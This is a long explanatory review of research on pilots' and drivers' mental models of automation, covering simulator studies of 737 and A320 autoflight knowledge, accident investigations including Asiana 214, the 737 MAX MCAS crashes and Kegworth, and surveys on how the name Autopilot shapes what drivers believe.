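Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, in 15 three-hour sessions on a simulator without motion. The instructor often stopped to ask questions, and the pilots' answers showed whether they could explain what they had just done. The course ended with a four-hour check in which each pilot had to perform set tasks, such as entering a flight plan or building a holding pattern.

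Crews learned these tasks quickly, and most trouble with basics such as data formats ended after the early sessions. Later in the course, their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together, for example what target vertical navigation was using, or what conditions had to be met before a mode would engage. The experienced pilots had described the same difficulties in the survey.

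Sarter and Woods blamed a style of teaching that gave pilots "recipes", fixed sequences of entries and button presses for particular tasks. Like the rote group on the starship panel, a pilot trained this way has nothing to reason from once the situation changes. Even explanations sometimes left pilots with what psychologists call inert knowledge, which they could state but not apply to a new situation. One pilot could describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal take-off, but might be unable to apply this to an abandoned one.

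How the pilots were paired may have made things worse. In six of the ten crews, only one pilot had flown a glass cockpit before. That pilot often had to wait while his partner learned the basics, and the partner sometimes kept questions to himself because he felt he was slowing things down. Sarter and Woods suggested supplementing the recipes with an overview of how the whole system works, but did not test whether it would help.

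### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then built a simulated flight around the trouble spots they had found. Twenty volunteers each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six had almost finished their training. An instructor played both the second pilot and the controller, while an observer recorded what happened and introduced failures. In quiet moments they asked the pilot what he expected the system to do next, or what he would do if something went wrong.

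Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an approach. The pilots did much worse on the less common questions.

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who did it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Include disconnecting the automatic throttle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name both mode labels that matter during take-off | 5 |
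| Say at what height go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving approach mode | 3 |
| Say how the system holds its speed on a VNAV path descent | 9 |
| Say what happens if the climb in vertical-speed mode is too steep | 9 |

The pilots got the take-off question just before they took off. The 737's automatic throttle controls the thrust levers up to 64 knots, when the label on the display changes from N1 to THR HOLD.

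Sixteen pilots said that they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots by pulling the levers back, using reverse thrust and braking, but none mentioned switching off the automatic throttle. If a pilot did this and let go of the levers, the levers would move forward again and the engines would build up towards take-off thrust while the pilot was trying to stop. When the experimenters asked directly about the automatic throttle, three of the pilots realised what they had left out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". One of the four who gave the right answer thought that switching off the automatic throttle was standard procedure and did not know the reason.

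Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not know the levers would move would reliably hold them. Because the pilots only described the procedure, the result shows what they knew but not what they would have done. An alert second pilot might also have switched off the autothrottle.

On an approach in cloud, the autopilot follows one radio beam that lines the aircraft up with the runway and another, the glideslope, that gives the angle of descent. A controller may suddenly tell the pilot to turn and hold altitude because of other traffic. On the 737-300, the altitude and heading buttons do nothing once the autopilot has captured both beams. The pilot has to either press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, switch off the autopilot and both sets of guidance bars, or retune the first navigation radio.

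Seven pilots knew no way to leave approach mode, and another seven suggested at least one method that works and one that does not. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would exit the mode, and five would have chosen another vertical mode. A pilot who suggests both kinds of method might try the wrong one first and have no time for a second attempt.

At about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the experimenters cut off the glideslope signal. The autopilot then keeps the aircraft descending at the same rate, which may no longer lead to the runway. The glideslope pointer and the guidance bars disappear, but no warning appears on the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The delay is an observer's estimate, because Sarter and Woods did not time the pilots.

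They report that 54% of pilots could say what the failure would do, but only 15% knew how its effect would differ below 1,500 feet, where the autopilot would disconnect. No whole number of pilots out of 20 comes to 54%, but both percentages fit a group of 13, so they are probably based on answers from only some of the pilots.

Experience can teach pilots about the reversion from vertical-speed mode. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew that too steep a climb would make the autopilot change modes, but none of the six new pilots did. If experience made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. Two of the experienced pilots also forgot to switch on a mode after entering new targets, once each, while five of the new pilots forgot a total of nine times.

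Experience also changed which modes pilots chose. For an unexpected descent from 29,000 feet, 79% of the experienced pilots reprogrammed the computer, because they had time. To join a radio course at low altitude, 93% used the simpler panel controls, which let them keep their eyes up. Sarter and Woods concluded that the new pilots tended to choose the most automated option whatever the situation. Their figures support this for the radio course, but in the two other tasks they compared, most new pilots used the panel controls.

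### How far to trust the simulator results

With only 20 pilots, the results are rough. If the sample had been random, 16 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 56% to 94% of pilots. But the pilots had volunteered in response to a notice or an approach from the training department. People who volunteer to have their knowledge tested are probably more confident in it than their colleagues, so the study may understate the gaps in pilots' knowledge.

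Sarter and Woods also chose questions on subjects that pilots were known to find difficult, so the study was better suited to finding gaps than to measuring how much of the system pilots understand. Most of these pilots got several important questions wrong, but that does not show that airline pilots get most questions about autoflight wrong.

Pilots, especially experienced ones, had more and worse problems in the simulator than the survey answers suggested. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods took this gap as a sign that pilots are overconfident about the automation, but they had not asked the same pilots to rate themselves before the test. Most people would also do better on a general question about their understanding than on a set of hard cases.

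The aircraft is also old, and some details, such as the 64-knot rule, matter only to people who fly that type or a related one. However, Vakil and Hansman found that manufacturers kept adding functions to later airliners, so a newer type is not necessarily easier to understand.

### Eighteen months on the Airbus

Experienced pilots in the simulator study knew more than new ones, but the comparison could not show when they had learned it. Hutchins and Barbara Holder interviewed the same 15 pilots repeatedly as they moved to the Airbus A320 from older jets, first during training and then after a few months, about a year and about 18 months of airline flying. In each interview after the first, the pilots talked through the last flight they had flown themselves. For about half the interviews, a researcher had also watched them from the spare cockpit seat.

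On the A320, a "selected" mode follows a target the pilot dials in, and a "managed" mode follows one from the computer. The pilots mastered the selected modes first. Hutchins (2012) reports in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* that most of the trouble came from managed descent. In this mode the computer works out a path that meets every altitude and speed limit on the way down and that the aircraft can fly at the planned speeds with its engines idling.

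A pilot has to combine several of these ideas to predict what the aircraft will do. For example, if the tailwind is stronger than the computer predicted, the aircraft covers ground faster and has to descend more steeply to stay on the path. With the engines already idling, it then tends to speed up. A pilot who thinks of the mode only as "the computer flies the descent" might mistake this for a fault. Hutchins concluded that after 18 months the pilots still did not fully understand the mode.

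He based part of this on word counts. He and Holder tracked how often pilots used 22 autoflight terms, and which terms they used together, in interviews totaling 336,000 words. Terms for selected modes were still the most common at 18 months, though terms for managed modes were gaining. This measure assumes that people talk most about what is prominent in their thinking. The counts might instead reflect which modes controllers' instructions allowed pilots to use that month, and they cannot show whether what the pilots said was true. Only seven of the 15 pilots gave the last interview, so the final stage is the least certain.

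Pilots of the same aircraft may also organise their knowledge differently. In a related study described by UC San Diego, pilots of the 757 and 767 judged how similar various vertical modes were. Some grouped modes by what the modes controlled, such as speed or path, and others by when pilots used them, such as in a climb or a descent. Grouping by use is a sensible way to choose a mode but gives little help in predicting what the mode will do outside its usual phase of flight.

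The project led Hutchins and his colleagues to redesign the computer-based lesson on managed descent with an airline and Airbus. They started from a gap they had found in line operations, but a better lesson would still need testing on pilots months later.

### Explaining a surprise on paper

In a later study that draws on work from 2015, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain why a properly working system had behaved unexpectedly. After excluding incomplete forms, they analysed replies from 178 pilots. All 178 answered the take-off question, and each of the other questions was answered by half of them. They could give as many explanations as they liked, and the table shows how many pilots gave only sound ones.

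| What happened | All explanations sound | None sound |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn towards the runway's radio beam, the aircraft flew through it | 83% | 9% |
| The pilot set a lower altitude during altitude capture, and the aircraft kept climbing | 49% | 42% |
| The pilot selected a new heading just after take-off, and the aircraft flew straight on | 48% | 32% |
| The pilot changed the runway in the computer, and the aircraft did not join the new approach | 29% | 58% |
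| The pilot programmed a descent correctly, and the aircraft missed its altitude limits | 21% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but these are numbers of pilots that somebody has labelled as percentages.

Mauro and colleagues explain the order by how much each situation resembles flying by hand. A pilot flying by hand who approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will also overshoot it. Altitude capture has no equivalent in hand flying, so the pilot has to remember a rule. The last two cases result from calculations and stored data that the cockpit does not show. When a runway changes, for instance, the computer may leave a gap in the route and keep the aircraft on its last heading. If the pilot makes the change before reaching a point that both approaches share, the gap does not appear, so the same action seems to work on some days and fail on others.

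Captains in the study had on average 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080, but neither rank nor hours was related to how well pilots explained the events. Pilots who thought the FMS more predictable did give better explanations, and those who thought it more complex gave better explanations of the missed descent. The FMS probably seems more predictable to pilots who already understand it, so these results don't show that airlines should persuade pilots that it is predictable. When the events were considered individually, pilots' views of the automation were related to their explanations for only two of the five.

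The finding about hours may be compatible with the earlier studies, in which experience helped. Sarter and Woods compared trainees with pilots who had flown the type for a year or two, whereas most of the pilots in the later study were well past that stage. *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit* (Sherry, Polson and Feary, 2001) cites research which found that pilots become skilled users of the FMS after 12 to 18 months on the line. Perhaps they learn most of what ordinary flying can teach them in that time, and another 7,000 hours add little. The A320 interviews only partly fit this explanation, because the pilots' understanding of managed modes was still improving at 18 months.

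### Have the gaps closed?

Autoflight still surprises pilots. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and found that each had about three surprises a year. These rarely had serious consequences, and fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. An Avi-Go news item reports a similar figure, two mode confusions a year, from researcher Joris Field's survey of 145 pilots, and says that vertical navigation was again the main source. It doesn't date the survey or detail its method, so it is only weak additional evidence.

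Even a well-informed pilot can be surprised by the automation when he is busy or a controller changes the plan, so a surprise does not always come from a gap in knowledge. De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used field data to compare two explanations: that a surprise is a failure in one pilot's thinking, or that it occurs when events stop fitting an interpretation of the flight that the crew and their instruments have built up together. Their data fitted the second explanation well. If they are right, teaching individual pilots more rules would not prevent every surprise.

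Complaints about training have also continued. In 2014 the Flight Safety Foundation wrote, in a guide quoted by Air Facts Journal, that many pilots poorly understood autoflight modes, partly because their training stressed correct "button pushing" over accurate mental models. In *Don't Let the Autoflight Bring You Down*, the flight instructor Chris Lutat (2024) thought reports to NASA's confidential reporting system showed that many pilots were still trying to work out the automation during the flight. This is one instructor's opinion, based on reports that pilots send in when something has gone wrong.

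The study of explanations is the best recent evidence that the gaps persist, because it tested pilots' knowledge of specific events. The pilots had no time pressure and no aircraft to fly, which should have helped them, but they had to write their answers from memory, without displays that might have reminded them. None of these later studies repeated Sarter and Woods's method of putting airline pilots through a flight full of awkward cases and recording what they knew. The later studies therefore suggest that pilots still have gaps of the same kind, but they don't show whether the gaps are smaller on current aircraft.

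### Why rare cases stay unlearned

A pilot in the 1998 survey flew about 530 hours a year, or about 265 flights if each lasted two hours. He would meet a situation that comes up once in 20 flights about 13 times a year, six or seven of them while he was flying, since the two pilots usually take turns at the controls. With some luck, he could learn it from those flights. But he may go many years without abandoning a take-off, and abandoned take-offs below 64 knots will be rarer still.

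The FMS makes this worse because pilots have to remember how to use it. Sherry and colleagues examined 102 tasks on the Boeing 777's system and found that 74% required a memorised sequence of actions. So did 46% of the tasks that came up less than once in 20 flights. For example, a pilot who wants to fly 20 miles to the right of the planned route has to type "R20", and nothing on the screen shows this format. Observers have seen crews at work find it by trial and error. Citing research on computer users, Sherry and colleagues estimate that people complete a rarely used step less than half the time without a prompt.

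Pilots can at least learn the format by trial and error, because the computer rejects every wrong attempt. Other cases give them much less to learn from. When the glideslope signal fails, the only change on the main display is that something disappears. When a runway change only sometimes leaves a gap in the route, pilots may conclude that the computer is unreliable and never look for the rule. A sudden change in the rate of climb is hard to miss, which may be why the reversion from vertical-speed mode was one of the things pilots did learn from experience.

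Pilots can also avoid the parts of the system they don't understand. When programming the computer becomes confusing, many switch to the simpler modes on the panel. Sarter and Woods found that pilots saw the panel and the computer as two separate systems, although engineers had designed them as one. Switching is usually the safe choice, but pilots do it before they find out what confused them. After a few years they have a small set of methods that they use well, and Javaux's frequential simplification may have caused them to forget some of the exceptions they learned in training.

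Sarter and Woods wanted training to continue after pilots had qualified, with simulator sessions on unusual cases and a chance to follow up on surprises. Mauro and colleagues would also change what pilots learn, so that for each mode they know what it controls, which data it uses, what its targets are, and what it does when it reaches them or fails to.

Approach mode shows how much this would help. A pilot who knows that the mode takes its targets from the radio beams could work out, without being told, that retuning the radio would end it. But he could not infer from this that the altitude-hold button has stopped working, so he would still have to memorise that and practise it.

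## Accident investigations: wrong beliefs reconstructed after the event

Most gaps in a pilot's knowledge never hurt anyone, and accident investigators study the ones that do. They often know the position of every lever to a fraction of a second, but they have to infer what the crew believed after the crash has happened, sometimes when none of the crew has survived.

### The autothrottle on Asiana 214

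On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear and the automation worked as its designers intended. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, and the captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The airport's glideslope was out of service, so the trainee had to manage the descent without it, which he had never done in a 777 outside a simulator.

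The 777's autothrottle has three relevant modes. In speed mode (SPD) it moves the thrust levers to hold the airspeed the pilot has selected. In thrust mode (THR) it sets the thrust for a climb or descent, while the nose angle controls the speed. In HOLD it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. The autopilot has a flight level change mode (FLCH), similar to the 737's level change mode, which climbs or descends to the selected altitude.

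The aircraft was too high, and the trainee selected FLCH to descend faster. The autopilot began to climb instead, because he had already set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if he abandoned the landing. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports that the NTSB investigator William Bramble thought the trainee had forgotten setting that altitude less than a minute earlier. Crow and colleagues give a similar example involving A320 crews.

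Albright's *Case Study* reprints long passages from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, and the table uses the timings from those passages.

| Seconds before impact | Approximate height (feet) and airspeed (knots) | What happened | Autothrottle mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550; 172 | The trainee selects FLCH, and the levers move forward | SPD changes to THR |
| 81 | 1,500; 169 | He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers back | THR |
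| 77 | 1,400; 167 | The levers reach idle | THR changes to HOLD |
| 67 | 1,200; 160 | He asks for the guidance bars off, and only his own go off | HOLD |
| 35 | 500; 137 | The aircraft is at its selected speed, with the engines idling | HOLD |
| 27 | 340; 132 | The speed drops below the reference speed for landing | HOLD |
| 11 | 124; 114 | A warning chime sounds | HOLD |
| 7 | 90; 110 | The instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD changes to THR |

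Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching off both sets of guidance bars before a visual landing, then switching the second pilot's back on. If both sets had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to SPD and held 137 knots, and the crew would have escaped without knowing it. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides, the two sets were never off at the same time.

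At 500 feet the airspeed matched what the pilots would have seen if the autothrottle had been holding it. But the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The airspeed fell for another 28 seconds before anyone added power.

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle would always keep the selected speed while it was on. He thought it took over again whenever a pilot let go of the levers, and that it would add full thrust if the aircraft became too slow, like a protection on the A320 he had flown before. The 777 has such a feature, called wake-up, which engages in the landing configuration when the speed has been 8 knots below the reference speed for one second, but it does not work in HOLD. Roger Cox, an NTSB operations investigator, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014)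 that all three pilots in the cockpit expected the autothrottle to engage.

If the automation had worked as the crew believed, the autothrottle would have activated at 124 knots, about 20 seconds before impact. Tests indicated that a pilot who abandoned the landing 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the seawall, so the protection the crew was relying on would probably have prevented the crash.

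The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to the trainee's "faulty mental model" of the automation. That is fair but incomplete, because several of the crew's mistakes were of other kinds. The trainee forgot an altitude he had set himself, nobody noticed the HOLD label, and the instructor missed a switch. A pilot who knew the HOLD rule but missed the label could have flown the same approach. Pizziol and colleagues built this kind of conflict into their simulator.

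### Was the belief peculiar to one pilot?

Investigators described the trainee's situation to four Asiana instructors and asked what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled the levers back. Two correctly answered that it would go to HOLD and stay there. One thought the levers would move forward again once the pilot let go, and one did not know. A simulator instructor who had trained Asiana's pilots since 2006 did not learn until 2012, from a manual update, that HOLD removes the low-speed protection.

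The investigators asked these questions after the crash, when every Asiana pilot must have been thinking about the subject, so the answers probably overstate what pilots knew before it. One captain admitted that he had learned the rule only after the accident.

Evidence from before the crash is better, because nobody could have shaped it to explain the crash. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, described a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot who had 500 hours on the 777. In 2010 the pilot was flying a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle follows essentially the same logic, and was alarmed to find that it did not maintain speed. Sumwalt wrote that Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals but did nothing for the 777, although this is hard to reconcile with the update that the simulator instructor remembered.

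A ground instructor who had met the exception several times had warned his students about it, including the trainee, calling it an "anomaly". But the course slides left it out, and the simulator lesson demonstrated the wake-up feature without the case in which it fails. A trainee who relied on that lesson would have believed that the protection was always there.

### A system the pilots had not heard of

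Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of two sensors reported too steep an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

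On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The pilots' mental model of the 737 therefore omitted MCAS rather than misrepresenting it, and they had to explain its effects using the systems they knew.

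A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain noticed the stabiliser moving and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and moved the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. He knew no more about MCAS than the crew that died, but a functional model was enough because he needed to know only what the switches did.

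Before the second crash, that of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about false nose-down commands and pointed pilots to the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have switched the stabiliser motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

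The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which relied on preliminary accident reports, is mostly about a different mistaken model, the one Boeing had of pilots. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it at once and follow the memorised procedure. It tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that triggered MCAS, so the test pilots did not experience most of what the airline crews faced. On all three flights, the fault also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed.

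Boeing had also expected pilots to treat continuous stabiliser movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts that stopped when a pilot trimmed against them, so its behaviour did not fit that description well. The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Pilots might have formed a model of MCAS if the cockpit had shown when it was working. Boeing rejected an indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the Indonesian investigators also blamed the Lion Air crew's communication and manual flying, so the pilots' lack of a model was one cause among several.

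### Kegworth: a wrong diagnosis that seemed to work

*When Mental Models Go Wrong* (Besnard, Greathead and Baxter, 2004) analyses an accident in which events seemed to confirm a false belief. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing out of London towards Belfast. The aircraft shook, and the pilots smelled smoke. The captain believed that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air, as it did on other aircraft he knew, so he concluded from the smoke that the fault was in that engine. When the pilots throttled it back, the shaking and the smell eased.

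The improvement came from disconnecting the autothrottle, which the pilots had done before throttling back the right engine. The autothrottle had been demanding climb power from the damaged left engine, which settled down once that demand stopped. The pilots shut down the healthy engine and turned towards East Midlands Airport. The left engine ran tolerably at low power during the descent, but it failed when they needed more thrust on the final approach. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near the village of Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

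Besnard and colleagues were interested in the moment when the shaking eased. With the autothrottle off, the vibration could be expected to ease whichever engine was faulty, but the pilots had acted on a belief and got the result it predicted, which most people would take as good evidence. The left engine's vibration gauge stayed high, which distinguished the two cases, but it was small, and similar gauges on older aircraft had a reputation for being unreliable.

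The Lion Air captain who landed safely had a better test, perhaps by luck. He switched the motor back on and the problem returned, so he knew it had not simply stopped by itself. The equivalent at Kegworth would have been to restore power briefly to the right engine. A sensible pilot would be reluctant to do that with an engine he thought was on fire, so a coincidence that seems to confirm a wrong belief is especially hard to detect when the suspected part is dangerous.

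### Two crashes with Autopilot engaged

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, drove under a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The NTSB's 2017 report found that the system had not been designed to detect crossing traffic. Tesla's manual told drivers to use it on roads without such traffic, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that his pattern of use indicated over-reliance on the system and a lack of understanding of its limits.

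What he did with his hands is weak evidence that he believed the car could detect crossing trucks. He may have known that it could not, but thought a truck unlikely or expected to look up in time. He could not be interviewed, and the record of his driving fits either explanation.

In a March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver already knew about the fault that killed him. He had told his family that Autopilot tended to steer towards a particular barrier on his way to work, and the car's records supported his account. The car steered into that barrier while he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, according to the NTSB. It is therefore not clear that better information about Autopilot's limits would have prevented the crash. Neither investigation could show how much the name Autopilot shapes drivers' beliefs; that question needs surveys and experiments.

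### Collections of cases

In April 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit*, by Baxter, Besnard and Riley, describes how the first officer mistakenly engaged go-around mode, which commands a climb, and then tried to force the nose down without disengaging that mode. The crash prompted the FAA to set up a team on human factors. The team's 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, drew on accident and incident reports and on the confidential reports that pilots send to NASA. It identified pilots' understanding of the automation's modes and limits as a general weakness.

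Seventeen years later the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint group of the FAA and the industry, produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It still listed mode errors as a common problem. According to Cox, the group also found that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety for many years, but that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and might be reluctant to step in.

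The two reports agree, but they are not fully independent, because they draw on similar files. How a case gets into a file also affects what the file contains. Baxter and colleagues distinguish detected from undetected mismatches between a pilot's model and the machine, and also allow for false alarms, in which the pilot perceives a mismatch that doesn't exist. Confidential reports can include only what a pilot noticed. Accident files contain mismatches that somebody noticed too late or failed to resolve. Neither source includes cases in which a pilot misunderstands a mode, never notices and lands safely.

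Researchers use these files partly because they have few alternatives. The thesis *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour* (Baxter, 2000) used the NASA database because pilots rarely misread the state of an aircraft and nobody can observe them doing it.

In an invented example, the pilot did not know a particular rule in seven of ten accidents involving a certain mode. If 70% of all pilots don't know the rule, not knowing it has no connection with crashing. If only 10% don't know it, the odds of not knowing it are 21 times higher among pilots who crashed (7 to 3) than among pilots in general (1 to 9). The accident files are the same in both cases, so an investigator also needs a survey of pilots who have not crashed.

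The 2013 group partly compared accidents with normal operations by including observers' records of ordinary flights. In the Asiana investigation, the NTSB made this comparison for one decision. The crew should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet because the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines at idle. The NTSB noted that crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to a landing, so this lapse does little to distinguish the Asiana crew from others.

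### What hindsight adds

Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than others did, and thought they would have predicted it. Accident investigators always know the outcome, so they can make the same mistake. It is hard now not to wonder how three pilots missed the HOLD label, which appeared in green on both pilots' displays with a box around it for ten seconds.

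Investigators on the same case can differ over why a crew failed to act. Cox finds it hard to understand why nobody acted sooner, given the clear weather, the runway in full view and several signs that the aircraft was low and slow. Bramble, in Rosenkrans, explains that people look where they expect to find something. The crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they had less reason to check it, and they were busy with the landing checklist and the descent. That explanation would fit almost any lapse of attention, but it is persuasive here because other evidence also indicates that the crew held this belief.

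Interviews are one source of such evidence, but surviving pilots have reasons to describe beliefs that make their actions understandable. The Asiana trainee also made admissions that reflected badly on him. He said that he was not confident in his understanding of the automation, and that he had worried about failing the flight if the approach lights showed he was too low. Moore, writing for the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the trainee was "astonished" that the system let the speed fall so far.

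Nobody could interview the Nagoya pilots after the accident, so Baxter and colleagues infer the mismatch from the first officer's struggle with the controls and the captain's puzzled remarks. This evidence shows that the aircraft did not do what the pilots expected, but not which mistaken belief they held. The first officer may have expected pushing on the control column to disconnect the autopilot, as it would have at greater heights, without knowing that this function did not work below 1,500 feet. Or he may have lost track of the mode, or thought he had already disengaged the autopilot. Rouse and Morris had the same problem with the helmsman, whose steering was consistent with several different beliefs.

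### Who gets the blame

A finding about a pilot's mental model can also bear on an argument about responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that Asiana told the NTSB that both its pilots and flawed automatic throttles were at fault, while Boeing blamed only the pilots. The companies disagreed about whether the throttles should have behaved as they did, and they could have disagreed about this even if they agreed on everything the trainee believed.

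The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2017) criticises what he calls the old view of human error, in which investigators explain a failure by looking for people's inaccurate assessments and bad judgments. Blaming an accident on a pilot's faulty mental model easily fits this pattern. Investigators can test such an explanation by asking whether a competent pilot who relied on the same manuals, lessons and displays would have formed the same belief. Such a pilot probably would have done so with the 777's wake-up feature, and certainly would have with MCAS. In such cases the system image is at fault, and retraining one pilot would not stop the next from making the same mistake.

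The NTSB listed the crew's errors as the probable cause of the Asiana crash. It also found that the system's complexity, and Boeing and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it, contributed to the crash. WGBH's *NTSB* (2014) quotes Christopher Hart, then the board's acting chairman, as saying that designers had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types".

### Why use accidents at all

Accidents remain the only evidence of what false beliefs do when trained crews are tired, busy and responsible for a full aircraft. No ethical experiment could reproduce those conditions, and simulator volunteers usually know that something is about to go wrong. Accident recordings are also better than those from most experiments. On Asiana 214, they show that the mode changed within a second of the thrust levers reaching idle, so nobody has to rely on the trainee, who couldn't recall whether he had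 pressed the button.

A single accident can also disprove an assumption. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in certain ways, and three flights showed that some pilots would respond differently. Estimating how many requires a different kind of study.

Investigators learn the most from an accident when they check whether other pilots share the belief they attribute to the crew. If the manuals and training produced that belief, other pilots should hold it too. The instructors' answers supported this in the Asiana case, although they came from one airline and were given after the crash. Before the board met, Sumwalt also asked the head of 777 training at another very large airline how well pilots had understood, before the crash, that the autothrottle would not wake up in HOLD. The training head replied that they had not understood it well at all.

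## Drivers and driver assistance: surveys, simulators and road studies

Most drivers, unlike airline pilots, get no formal training on their automation. Studies, mostly of adaptive cruise control (ACC), have examined how a system's name, written descriptions of it, its dashboard display and drivers' time on the road shape what drivers believe about it.

### What the systems do and where they stop working

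SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. ACC or lane centring alone is Level 1. A car that does both at once is Level 2, and its driver must still watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the car watches the road, but the driver must take over when prompted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, wrote in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that the cars then on sale offered only Level 1 or 2 automation. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system.

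The table lists situations that such systems may handle badly. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) built several of them into a driving simulator for their study *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems).

| Situation | What the system may do | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped vehicle in the lane | Fail to detect it and keep going | Brake |
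| A motorcycle, or a car driving partly on the shoulder | Fail to detect it and speed up | Brake |
| A truck in the next lane on a bend | Treat it as the vehicle ahead and slow down | Usually nothing |
| A car ahead that goes over the crest of a hill | Lose track of it | Be ready to brake |
| Faded or missing lane lines | Stop steering, sometimes with only a change of icon | Steer |
| A sharp bend | Steer too little to stay in the lane | Steer |

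Driver assistance systems have trouble with stationary vehicles partly because radar picks up echoes from signs and bridges as well as from cars. Makers of many systems have filtered out objects that aren't moving so that the car doesn't brake for every bridge, but the filter can also remove a stopped truck.

The most dangerous cases look like normal driving until late. In one of Carney and colleagues' events, the driver has set the ACC to 70 miles an hour and is following a car at 65. That car moves to the left lane, revealing a slow motorcycle. The ACC doesn't detect the motorcycle and accelerates towards 70. It also accelerates when a slower car moves aside and the road ahead is clear, which the driver has probably seen many times.

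Many cars with ACC also have automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard when a collision is close. If emergency braking stops the car behind a stationary queue, the driver could easily conclude that ACC had detected the queue.

### What a name suggests

The crash investigations did not settle how much the name Autopilot shapes what drivers believe. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 IIHS telephone survey of 2,005 drivers that tested the names of five Level 2 systems. Each driver heard two randomly chosen names, without the carmaker's brand, and said whether various activities would be safe while the system was on.

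Among respondents asked about the name Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and, according to the InsideEVs article *IIHS*, 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Autopilot also had the highest percentage for every other activity in the survey, including reading a book and texting. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, against 3% for the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so the sampling error on the 48% is three or four percentage points either way.

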